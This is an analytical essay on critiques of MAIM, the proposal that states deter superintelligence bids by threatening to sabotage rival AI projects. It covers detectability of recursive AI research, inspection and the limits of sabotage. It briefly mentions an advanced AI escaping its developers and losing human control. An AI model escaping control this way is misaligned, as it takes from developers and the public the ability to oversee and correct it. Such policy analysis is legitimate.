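# Critiques of MAIM deterrence: can rival AI breakouts be detected and stopped?

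## What MAIM claims and what kind of deterrence it is

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a situation in which states refrain from bidding for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage any such bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about how great powers will behave as one of them nears superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), nuclear deterrence based on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike.

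Besides deterrence, the paper recommends nonproliferation (keeping advanced chips and models away from terrorists and rogue states) and competitiveness (making chips at home and using AI in the economy and the military). These are more conventional than MAIM, which is the part that drew the criticism. MAIM also bears directly on a current policy idea, a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the post that announced the paper, Hendrycks calls such a project ill-advised because rival states would wreck it. They could easily find its datacenters, many American AI researchers have family in rival countries, and securing the work against a superpower would take time and money that the US needs to stay competitive.

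### The argument

The case for MAIM starts from the premise that other states have reason to fear for their survival if one state builds a superintelligence. That state can dominate all the others if it keeps control of the system, and it endangers everyone, including its allies, if it loses control. The premise is easier to accept than it first looks because, as a commenter under the announcement pointed out, a government need only believe that superintelligence is possible, not that AI is hard to control.

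Hendrycks grants that for a superintelligence to deliver domination, it would probably have to undermine nuclear deterrence, and he calls that "a high bar". The paper points to possible "superweapons" that might do this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, emphasize speed more than any one weapon. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new breakthroughs faster than anyone else could respond. The most likely route to this advantage is an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems design the next generation through fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja add that promises of good behavior would not help much, since an American promise to use its superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

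The paper infers from this that states will disable a project that threatens them. They have the motive, and the paper argues that they also have the means, because frontier datacenters are too large and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. It then argues that governments can foresee all this, and that a state has less reason to bid for dominance if it expects rivals to ruin the attempt.

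That last step depends on a further premise. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, makes it explicit, using the US as the leader and China as the state making threats. Both authors work on AI policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. China must prefer risking war to living under American domination, and the US must prefer giving up some AI development to fighting China. If the leader would rather fight, or doesn't believe the threat, the argument leads to war or a race rather than restraint.

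They also doubt that being first means dominating. Capabilities might never jump suddenly, and when they wrote, China was only about six months behind. A lagging state might steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Nuclear forces might also stay secure enough to strike back. An unnamed commenter defending the paper replied under the article that the gap between states matters, not how capable any one of them is. Six months is a small gap while research moves at its usual pace but may be a huge one during a recursion. On this view, stealing weights is arguably itself a maiming attack, the paper's term for any sabotage of a rival's AI project, because it narrows the gap. The commenter accepted that if both sides were confident the gap would stay small, neither would have much reason to sabotage the other.

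So a good deal depends on whether the advantage arrives suddenly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a deterrence scholar at the US policy research organization RAND, says he thinks it won't. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years of validation and manufacturing between a discovery and any real-world advantage. But he also says that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, which somewhat limits the objection, because MAIM needs leaders to fear a sudden loss of position, whether or not they are right to fear it.

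In Mazarr's reading, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think this way so far. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little prompting to spy on rival AI projects and prepare attacks on them, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. This is a convincing argument that agencies would prepare attacks, but it gives less reason to think a head of government would order one.

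### The escalation ladder and the conditions for stability

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the threatened responses as an escalation ladder, from mild and hidden to severe and open. The ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run so that the model turns out worse than its builders expected. It then rises to overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on datacenters, and finally broader hostilities against targets that may have nothing to do with AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes much the same ladder and adds attacks on the AI chip supply chain.

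One reason for a state to escalate gradually, rather than start with a missile strike, is that a mild first response gives the rival a chance to back down. Another is that nobody knows how well the mild methods work, so a state has to try them to find out whether it needs harsher ones.

The paper proposes measures to make this standoff more stable. States should make the escalation ladder clear to each other in advance, so that a limited attack is recognized as limited. They should build datacenters far from cities, so that a strike on one would not cause mass casualties. They should also open their projects to some form of inspection, and may threaten sabotage to obtain it from each other. Hendrycks suggests that AI systems might do the inspecting. A model could examine a rival's code and report only whether it complies.

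The strangest of the measures is that states should refrain from hardening, which means protecting AI projects from sabotage by burying, dispersing, securing or concealing them. Governments normally protect their most valuable technology, but here they would stay vulnerable to cyberattacks and covert sabotage so that rivals have options milder than a missile strike. Hardening would remove those milder options first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence would then depend solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

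### Denial, punishment and the seven conditions

David Abecassis compares MAIM with the older theory of deterrence in *Refining MAIM*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the essay in April 2025, in a series that presents its authors' views and not the institute's. The essay describes deterrence as attaching a penalty to an action to make it less attractive. The deterring state announces a red line, the act that triggers its response, and credibly commits to responding.

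Deterrence can work by denial or by punishment. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gains even if the act succeeds, as with sanctions against an aggressor that wins its war. MAIM relies mostly on denial, since it threatens to make a rival's AI project fail. But the top of its escalation ladder, attacks on targets outside AI, is punishment, because such attacks hurt the rival without stopping a training run.

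Suppose, for illustration, that a government values success at a hundred times the project's cost. If it weighs only expected value, denial alone must push the chance of success below one in a hundred to deter it. If the government also expects a punishment equivalent to losing fifty times the project's cost, whether or not it succeeds, a chance of success below about one in two is enough to deter it. This assumes that anyone can still punish a state that has a superintelligence, which is a large assumption. Pure denial has to be closer to perfect as the prize grows, and MAIM's own first premise is that the prize is enormous.

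Hendrycks and Khoja's reply quotes a related complaint from RAND researchers that the threat adds little, because a state loses its program whether it halts the program itself or suffers a maiming attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. It forces that state to divert resources from research to protection, and if the threats apply specifically to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, they push the state toward other methods. These effects are more modest than deterrence in the usual sense. Hendrycks and Khoja add that, in practice, they don't believe a state facing such a response would race at all costs.

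Abecassis draws on Mazarr's earlier work for a checklist of what successful deterrence requires:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the deterring state is willing to carry it out.
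6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival responds to costs and benefits.

Conditions 1 to 3 concern red lines, 4 and 5 the credibility of the threat, and 6 and 7 the rival's own calculation. Abecassis illustrates these conditions with Taiwan. The US wants to deter a Chinese invasion. The implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, and the threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic damage. China cannot invade without crossing that line, and a large invasion would be hard to miss.

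MAIM has more trouble meeting the conditions on this list. Its main proposed red line is the recursion, and critics doubt that an outside government could recognize one in time. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. The threat would then have to rely on punishment, which is usually the less stable kind of deterrence. Abecassis is less sure how a rival would weigh the risk. Leaders are often risk-averse, so a high chance of losing a vast investment might deter them even where the expected value favors trying. But the same uncertainty could feed worst-case thinking and push them to gamble.

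### Prediction or advice

"States will sabotage each other's AI projects" and "states should keep their AI projects open to sabotage" are different claims. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs them, and it is easy to see why. The abstract says that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture". The summary in Hendrycks's announcement says that the world is "already approaching" such a dynamic, and that maintaining it could require care. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that presented the paper in the week of its release, expects MAIM to "become the default regime" as nations wake up to it, and a paragraph later tells the US to make clear that destabilizing rival projects will provoke retaliation. That is a description of the present, a forecast and a piece of advice, all under one name. (The paper does say that it is not advocating attacks.)

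Another commenter under the announcement, otherwise friendly to the paper, disliked how it kept presenting outcomes its authors wanted as inevitable while also arguing for them. The commenter thought the paper was trying too hard to be a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney conceded that the paper could have been clearer, and separated its descriptive claim from its normative one. The descriptive claim is that states can currently watch and cripple any AI project that needs vast centralized computing power, and have reason to do so when a rival is pulling far ahead or seems likely to lose control. The normative claim is that states should work to keep things that way as the facts change, for instance if training comes to need less centralized hardware or if companies tighten their security. A state could enforce some of this alone, by threatening to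 maim any project that starts building a large underground datacenter, but other parts need agreement between states.

Stated this way, the two claims are compatible, but the meaning of "MAIM" seems to have changed. In March 2025, it named a condition that states were already in. By September, Hendrycks and Khoja were calling the default "unstructured preemption" and describing MAIM as the framework that would turn it into something more stable. This change makes the proposal easier to defend, because a critic who shows that the default is dangerous now supports the argument for MAIM. It also means that evidence for the default is no longer evidence that MAIM would work.

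*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a regime like MAIM "may be a default" and lists precedents: American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program, Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These are good evidence that states sabotage dangerous projects, but in none of them did two rivals both hold back because each could sabotage the other's work. Abecassis also asks why, if this kind of deterrence already exists, we don't see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls.

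### How far the comparison with MAD goes

Wildeford and Delaney list seven things that made nuclear deterrence work and check whether MAIM has them. They consider four missing (the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding) and three doubtful.

| What MAD relies on | What they find in MAIM |
|---|---|
| A clear red line: a nuclear launch | No single unmistakable event. A state can advance by salami slicing, in steps so small that no single one justifies a response |
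| Visible attacks | Developers could hide or disperse a project, and even an open one is hard for a rival to judge |
| Clear attribution | AI-enabled attacks could imitate another country's methods |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Nobody knows whether defenses would hold against advanced AI attacks |
| Retaliation that almost certainly succeeds | Maiming attacks are unproven, and a state could rebuild datacenters or move its training elsewhere |
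| Weapons that stay under control | An advanced AI system might escape its developers |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test. They write that the parallel with MAD was "pedagogical" and that MAIM is a form of preemption. A state sabotages a rival's project because it sees an imminent threat, even if no one has attacked it, so it doesn't matter whether a retaliatory force would survive. Attribution doesn't matter either, because the prospect of sabotage can deter a state even if it could never learn who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program.

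The reply is right about the table's rows on attribution and on surviving a first strike. Both treat MAIM as one country's AI attacking another's, a mistake the defender in the comments also corrected. Wrecking a rival's AI project does not generally stop the rival from wrecking yours. The other rows still hold with small changes of wording. A preempting state still has to recognize the moment to act, see it in time and have an attack that works, and its rival still has to know all this beforehand. The possible loss of control can count for or against MAIM, since it is also one of the reasons to maim. It also doesn't help that the TIME op-ed spoke of retaliation.

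The point about attribution is also in some tension with another claim in the same essay. Hendrycks and Khoja say that where communication has failed, early sabotage can itself serve as the message that a state has crossed a line. But the message is lost if engineers mistake a spoiled training run for an ordinary bug, and a government that can't tell who spoiled the run doesn't know whose line it crossed. Anonymous sabotage can raise the expected cost of a project, but it can't signal much.

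The comparison with Iran may be better, but Iran could not do the same to the US. Unlike in ordinary preemption, either side can use MAIM against the other, and Mazarr thinks this is what makes it dangerous. He argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, because nuclear peace came from the futility of striking first when the other side's forces would survive to retaliate, whereas MAIM makes the first strike the instrument of policy. Mazarr would have the US and China promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and would harden and disperse AI infrastructure so that an attack gained little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, likewise look for stability in a more resilient AI ecosystem, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* advises the opposite.

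Both camps can claim the Cold War as a precedent, because under MAD each side protected its missiles but left its cities exposed. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses helped keep the cities exposed. Mazarr wants AI projects to be protected like the missiles, while Hendrycks and colleagues want them to be vulnerable like the cities. Their version may also have a protected half, since the hackers and missiles that would carry out an attack are mostly outside the AI projects at risk. But Mazarr argues that a state that reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it will be able to block the attack, so this protection may fail just when its rivals need it.

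The defender in the comments agreed that MAIM is less stable than MAD because states have limited visibility into rival projects and can't be sure a maiming attack would work. The commenter did not think either was a problem yet, given "terrible security and few frontier datacenters", but expected that states would eventually have to deal with both. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to forestall destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify, so they don't need it to be as permanent as MAD.

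## Whether the red line can be defined and observed

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish an intelligence recursion, MAIM's main red line, from research in which AI only assists people. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and the copies design the next generation. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

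The red line is crossed when people no longer do any of the research. That is clear in principle, but a rival government has to notice the change from outside, early enough to act on it.

### A line on a slope

Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, objects that nothing marks the moment when a rival crosses the red line, because each new model speeds up researchers only a little more than the last. A rival can therefore advance in steps that nobody wants to attack a datacenter over, such as automating one more part of its debugging. Abecassis says this problem, known as salami slicing, is familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan.

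A state could draw the line earlier, at the abilities that would make a recursion possible, but Abecassis sees problems with that too. Because AI abilities advance broadly, a company that sets out to build a better programming model will probably get a better AI researcher as well, so a line around research ability would also cover ordinary commercial products. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be, even at something as narrow as finding software vulnerabilities. And a model can improve after testing, through further training or better scaffolding (the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks).

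In April 2025 this was mostly a forecast. As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, and one of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on the change. Its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and that a fully self-improving AI was "not there yet". By September, Anthropic was saying publicly that Claude "leads" about a quarter of its AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

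METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, made the most careful estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used those numbers in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) to calculate that AI alone now speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7.

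Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this implies a far larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Roughly, the argument is that progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. For illustration, if the two used to contribute equally, and total progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three. Better algorithms in turn require both labor and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of compute hasn't sped up, labor has to rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra then goes up to perhaps ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

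Within a few months of 2026, one could describe the same company as two, eight or ten times faster, or as one-quarter automated. The date on which a company crossed a red line such as "AI does most of the work" or "AI doubles the pace" would therefore depend on the measure, and a state that wanted to keep going could choose whichever measure suited it.

### A threshold that somebody tried to apply

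Anthropic's safety policy contains the closest thing to a real test of such a line. According to Cotra, the company considers a threshold met when it observes or expects capability gains at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research is a plausible cause. This threshold is well short of a recursion, but it is numerical, Anthropic wrote it down in advance, and the people applying it could look at any internal data they wanted.

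Anthropic and METR had trouble telling how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company conceded in the private version of the same report that it might plausibly have passed 2 already, and METR, a nonprofit, calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

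The next statements about the threshold came within about a week. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra argued on November 6 that it already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic wrote on November 9 that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that it told investors the next day that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models.

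Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. It is still hard to base a threat of sabotage on such a distinction. A foreign agency that had stolen all of these documents would have known that Anthropic was close to the line, but not which day it crossed.

Outside forecasters did no better. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues' model gave under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. In August the AI Futures Project was weighing several measures of how much AI helps programmers and researchers. They ranged from 1.04 times, in a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, to 4 times, in a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about the level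 of risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

I would not conclude that a recursion could never be recognizable.

Full automation of AI research may be easier to spot than partial automation. Lifland and colleagues describe a "Superhuman AI Researcher" as roughly the point where a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, and spies who follow well-known scientists might notice that those scientists had little left to do. But this signal would come late. Research could accelerate greatly before full automation, a possibility that METR's May review criticized Anthropic for overlooking. A developer could also keep a few people to approve experiments, so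 that its research never became "fully" autonomous.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement its core business plan. On that reading, a rival can learn from the prospectus that Anthropic intends to cross the red line, but not when.

### What can be seen from outside

A nuclear test is easier to detect than an AI breakout. Rehman (2025), in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, recalls that Washington learned of the first Soviet atomic test from paper filters on British and American weather aircraft, which picked up radioactive dust from the explosion. Even then, some senior officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw corroborating intelligence. Rehman doubts that any comparable detector will exist for a superintelligence or a recursion.

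Governments would have to rely on proxies instead. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too heavily on compute, chips and datacenters as proxies. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which published both this critique and his reply.) Progress can also come from new algorithms, new architectures or more efficient use of data, none of which satellites can photograph. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending far less than American developers had spent on comparable models. It surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, and possibly the intelligence agencies.

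Hendrycks and colleagues call compute the most robust tracker of AI capabilities, and cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's compute and its benchmark scores. But the scaling relationship they describe spans fifteen orders of magnitude. A correlation over such a range can be very high and still be little help in telling which of two leading labs is ahead, or by how much. The Anthropic case supports Arnold here. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, so an agency that monitored only chips would have missed it.

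Arnold also expects development to be dispersed. At least a dozen American labs are building frontier models, some of them across several sites, and there are more labs in allied countries. This seems his weakest point for now, since a dozen organizations is not many for a large intelligence service to watch. Dispersal would matter more if training no longer needed huge datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help by then, and Arnold answers that nobody has built them yet.

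Lax security partly makes up for bad proxies. Hendrycks and colleagues write that spying on most AI companies takes only an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. Arnold agrees that security at Western labs is shockingly poor, but he thinks China's labs are much harder to infiltrate, which would let China observe more than the US could. Chinese companies do release many of their models openly, so the US can learn something without spying. Western labs don't seem to have fixed their security in 2026. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the model's weights.

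As Arnold says, a spy who can see how far a rival has got can often copy its methods too. On MAIM's escalation ladder, reading a developer's messages is only espionage, while stealing model weights counts as covert sabotage. A company that finds an intruder in its network may not know which of the two the intruder was attempting. The company also has a reason to improve its security, or to plant false information that makes its progress look slower than it is.

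Intelligence agencies keep what they know secret, but METR's visit to Anthropic gives a rough idea of what a skilled outsider can learn with the company's help. METR's team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, without unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Its central estimate was a doubling of pace, but Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks were analyzed, and fell to 1.4 times when the analysis included other labs' models. METR says that much of the non-public evidence had several plausible interpretations. A foreign agency might steal material that Anthropic withheld from METR, but would have to interpret that material without anyone to ask.

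### False alarms

Arnold worries that an agency might miss a new architecture, or might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence.

A hypothetical example shows how common false alarms could be. Suppose that agencies watch 1,000 suspicious projects, of which 50 (5%) are real breakouts. They correctly flag 90% of the real breakouts, or 45, and wrongly flag 10% of the 950 harmless projects, or 95. Although the agencies would judge 90% of all projects correctly, only 45 of the 140 they flagged, or about 32%, would be real breakouts, because harmless projects are so much more common.

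A second source of the same quality would raise the figure to about 81% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's, but often they wouldn't be. Satellite images of a new datacenter and customs records of its chips could both be accurate without showing what the chips were for. The example also makes the agencies' task easier by assuming that each project either is a breakout or isn't. If the difference is one of degree, two analysts with identical facts could disagree about which projects belong among the 50.

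Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would be frightened and poorly informed in any case. States would indeed be frightened without MAIM, but a policy of attacking projects that look dangerous depends more on good information than a policy of protecting one's own projects does. Poor visibility therefore counts against MAIM more than against some of its alternatives.

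### Inspection under threat

Inspections are the natural way to find out whether a rival has crossed the red line, and the MAIM proposal would have states demand them under threat of sabotage. Abecassis calls this circular because the threat works only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to tell.

One way around this problem is to make the refusal of inspection the red line, since a refusal is easy to see. But Abecassis notes that a state enforcing this line would have to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, such as harmless AI projects or assets outside AI. He considers this unprecedented and expects states to resist it as blackmail and distrust any transparency it produced.

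Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a state that hardens its projects and ignores demands for transparency as having confirmed its belligerent intentions. But a state can have ordinary reasons to keep inspectors out. Anthropic invited in the nonprofit METR, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. If a company withholds such evidence from a friendly nonprofit, a state's refusal to admit a rival superpower's inspectors is weak evidence of belligerence.

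AI inspectors might solve the secrecy problem, but they would still need a rule to apply, and METR's experience suggests that the hard part is often judging what the evidence means. Simpler published measures may help more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world can't currently see inside AI labs. It proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its compute. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators. A treaty could borrow measures like these, but at present a company reports them about itself to the public, not to rival states that might attack it.

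### Whether a vague line is good enough

Hendrycks and Khoja's more basic reply is that critics ask for too much precision. They think the recursion is already a specific line, and that disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AIs is engineering its successors without people. They agree that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague to deter anyone, but they deny that deterrence needs exact lines announced in advance. In their view, states can start with strategic ambiguity, leaving a rival unsure exactly what would trigger a response, and make the line more precise through continuing dialogue about specific developments.

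The main example of a vague red line is the American power grid. US generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has specified how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the grid.

The advantage of ambiguity is that a rival advancing in small steps risks a response with each one, whereas a precise line would show it how far it could go. But the grid example is a poor guide to AI recursion. When a cyberattack blacks out a city, the victim knows at once that something has happened, because it happens on the victim's own territory. The only ambiguity is how large an attack would bring a nuclear response. With a recursion, the threatening state may not know whether anything has happened at all, and its rival knows this. A rival that expects to escape notice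 may be less afraid of an uncertain response.

Hendrycks and Khoja also point to the law, where deliberately vague words like "reasonable" constrain behavior quite well. These words work because courts hear evidence from both sides, usually after the event, and build up decisions that show people what the words mean. A government deciding whether to maim a project would have to judge alone, in advance, on stolen evidence. Dialogue could supply some of what courts provide, and it is the most promising part of the reply. If Washington and Beijing had discussed a doubling of research speed before 2026, they might have agreed on how to measure it, but neither would have learned from those talks what the other's labs were doing.

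### Drawing the line earlier

Abecassis would move the red line to something easier to observe, either the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in datacenters big enough for frontier AI. Chip factories and datacenters are large and hard to hide, and a state would not have to guess what a model inside a datacenter could do. There would also be much more time between a violation and any dangerous result. But such a line would forestall advanced AI altogether, along with whatever medicine, science and economic growth it would have brought. MAIM was meant to keep most of those benefits and forbid only the destabilizing projects.

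Hendrycks and Khoja don't rule out earlier lines. They say most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If those projections are wrong, the inspections that MAIM encourages could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. This brings the two sides closer, but it may put the steps in the wrong order, because inspecting AI research is harder than counting large datacenters, which states can begin doing with the satellites they already have. A regime could start by monitoring compute and add closer inspection later, without first settling what counts as a recursion.

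Abecassis's proposal would still need regular updates. DeepSeek-R1 is a problem for it as well as for MAIM, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips. If AI is now speeding up the search for those algorithms, a fixed limit on compute would permit more capable systems every year, and states would have to keep lowering it.

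## Whether sabotage could stop a project in time

A state that notices a recursion in a rival's labs must still choose a response and carry it out before the recursion produces a superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that detection and response together must take less time than the rival needs for a breakout, the move from tolerated development to a lead nobody can reverse. Estimates of both times are still guesses.

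### How long a recursion would take

Abecassis, in the MIRI essay, says that some people find it plausible that a recursion would move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. He gives no figure, but Hendrycks and Khoja read him as meaning "days to weeks". Their own figure is months to years, and they don't name the projections behind it. Neither side offers much evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja also give some support to the faster view elsewhere in their essay, where they warn that a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" starting machine-speed research, and quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on doing a decade's worth of research in "a year, or a month".

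Even the slower of Altman's two speeds, which matches the tenfold speedup that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their example, is a problem for MAIM. If a government takes one month to confirm what it has detected, another to decide and a third to act, the rival would make 30 months of progress at the old pace in that time. The government's own labs would make three, so the gap would grow by 27 months. A rival that began six months ahead, roughly the American lead over China that Wildeford and Delaney described, would be 33 months ahead when the attack came.

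Whether sabotage could stop a project in time depends heavily on how much AI speeds up progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, so three months would yield about five months of progress at the unassisted pace. At a decade of progress per month, three months would yield 30 years. These figures assume the full speedup from the first day, and a recursion that gathered speed slowly would leave more time. A government that took three months to respond would lose little today but could be far too late once a recursion was running, which is a good reason to act before one starts.

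Hendrycks and Khoja expect cyber commands to have attacks ready, which would shorten the third month but not the second. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expresses less confidence that slow-moving governments would develop sabotage methods in time. It also suggests making breakouts take longer. Countries could dismantle datacenters, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. But once AI systems can automate AI research, a breakout might be quick even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones, and it would be hard to verify that a rival had done so.

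A state that waits too long to sabotage a rival's project may not only fall behind but also lose the ability to stop it. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), published by RAND, argued that a state with superintelligence could block attacks. If so, a maiming attack would have to come before the leader reaches superintelligence, and the threat of one gives the leader a reason to hurry.

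This argument fits poorly with the rest of Mazarr's view, since he expects the advantages of advanced AI to require years of testing and manufacturing. Missile defenses also have to be manufactured. A new superintelligence might shut hackers out of its datacenters fairly soon and still be unable to stop a hypersonic missile. Hendrycks and colleagues say no above-ground datacenter can currently be defended against one. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage, the methods they prefer, would then stop working before missile strikes did.

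### Failure or delay

Even if the attack comes in time, Abecassis expects only a delay, partly because developers watch a model's performance closely during its main training run. They would probably notice interference before the end of the run and could go back to the last good version. Hendrycks and colleagues think interference would be harder to notice, because training runs are unpredictable even without it. But slower detection only lengthens the delay. Developers who need two months to realize something is wrong and another month to find the cause have lost about three months, and they still have the earlier version.

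Attacks that destroy hardware have trouble reaching enough of it. Abecassis cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment program. It is probably the most famous success of its kind, yet he says it likely affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. Its makers wanted it to stay hidden, so the low figure may partly reflect caution. Still, AI hardware looks like a harder target because the chips differ in type, sit in many places and belong to different organizations, and operators who see damage spreading can turn off the power.

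Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which participants act out an AI race. The American and Chinese sides have commonly sabotaged each other in secret, slowing both projects. He admits that the sample is limited, but he had not yet seen a game in which hacking, espionage or even missile strikes halted AI development. Such games are weak evidence about how well sabotage works, because the people running them have to decide its effects. They are somewhat better evidence about how the victims behave, and players who were losing time to sabotage kept going.

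Delaying a project for long would take a lot of sabotage. If attackers halve its rate of progress for six months, it does three months' work in that time and finishes three months late. If recursion had already made the project ten times faster, halving its speed would still leave it at five times its old pace, and it would make 30 months of ordinary progress during the six-month attack. To hold it to its old pace, attackers would have to cut its speed by 90% for as long as the danger lasted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* doubts that they could keep this up, because they might run out of methods as they used them and the defenders improved.

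A delay may still give the attacker enough time to catch up or negotiate, and Hendrycks and Khoja only want to hold off destabilizing projects for some years. In a close race, a three-month delay would erase half of a six-month lead. But the delay helps only if the leader doesn't sabotage the attacker in return, and in the exercises both sides used sabotage.

As a deterrent, delay is weaker. Abecassis doubts that it would put off a state that hopes to dominate the world.

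### What the strikes on Iran achieved

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program. The US had bombed Iran's three main nuclear sites three months earlier. According to JNS (2026), US intelligence thought before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb within three to six months, and afterwards that it would need roughly nine to twelve. Strikes by the world's strongest air force on a much weaker country therefore added about six months.

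The US and Israel began attacking Iran again in late February 2026. In May, Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters that two months of war had not changed the estimate. The war is an imperfect test of a second round of strikes on nuclear sites, because the new attacks were mainly on conventional military targets, though Israel did hit several significant nuclear facilities.

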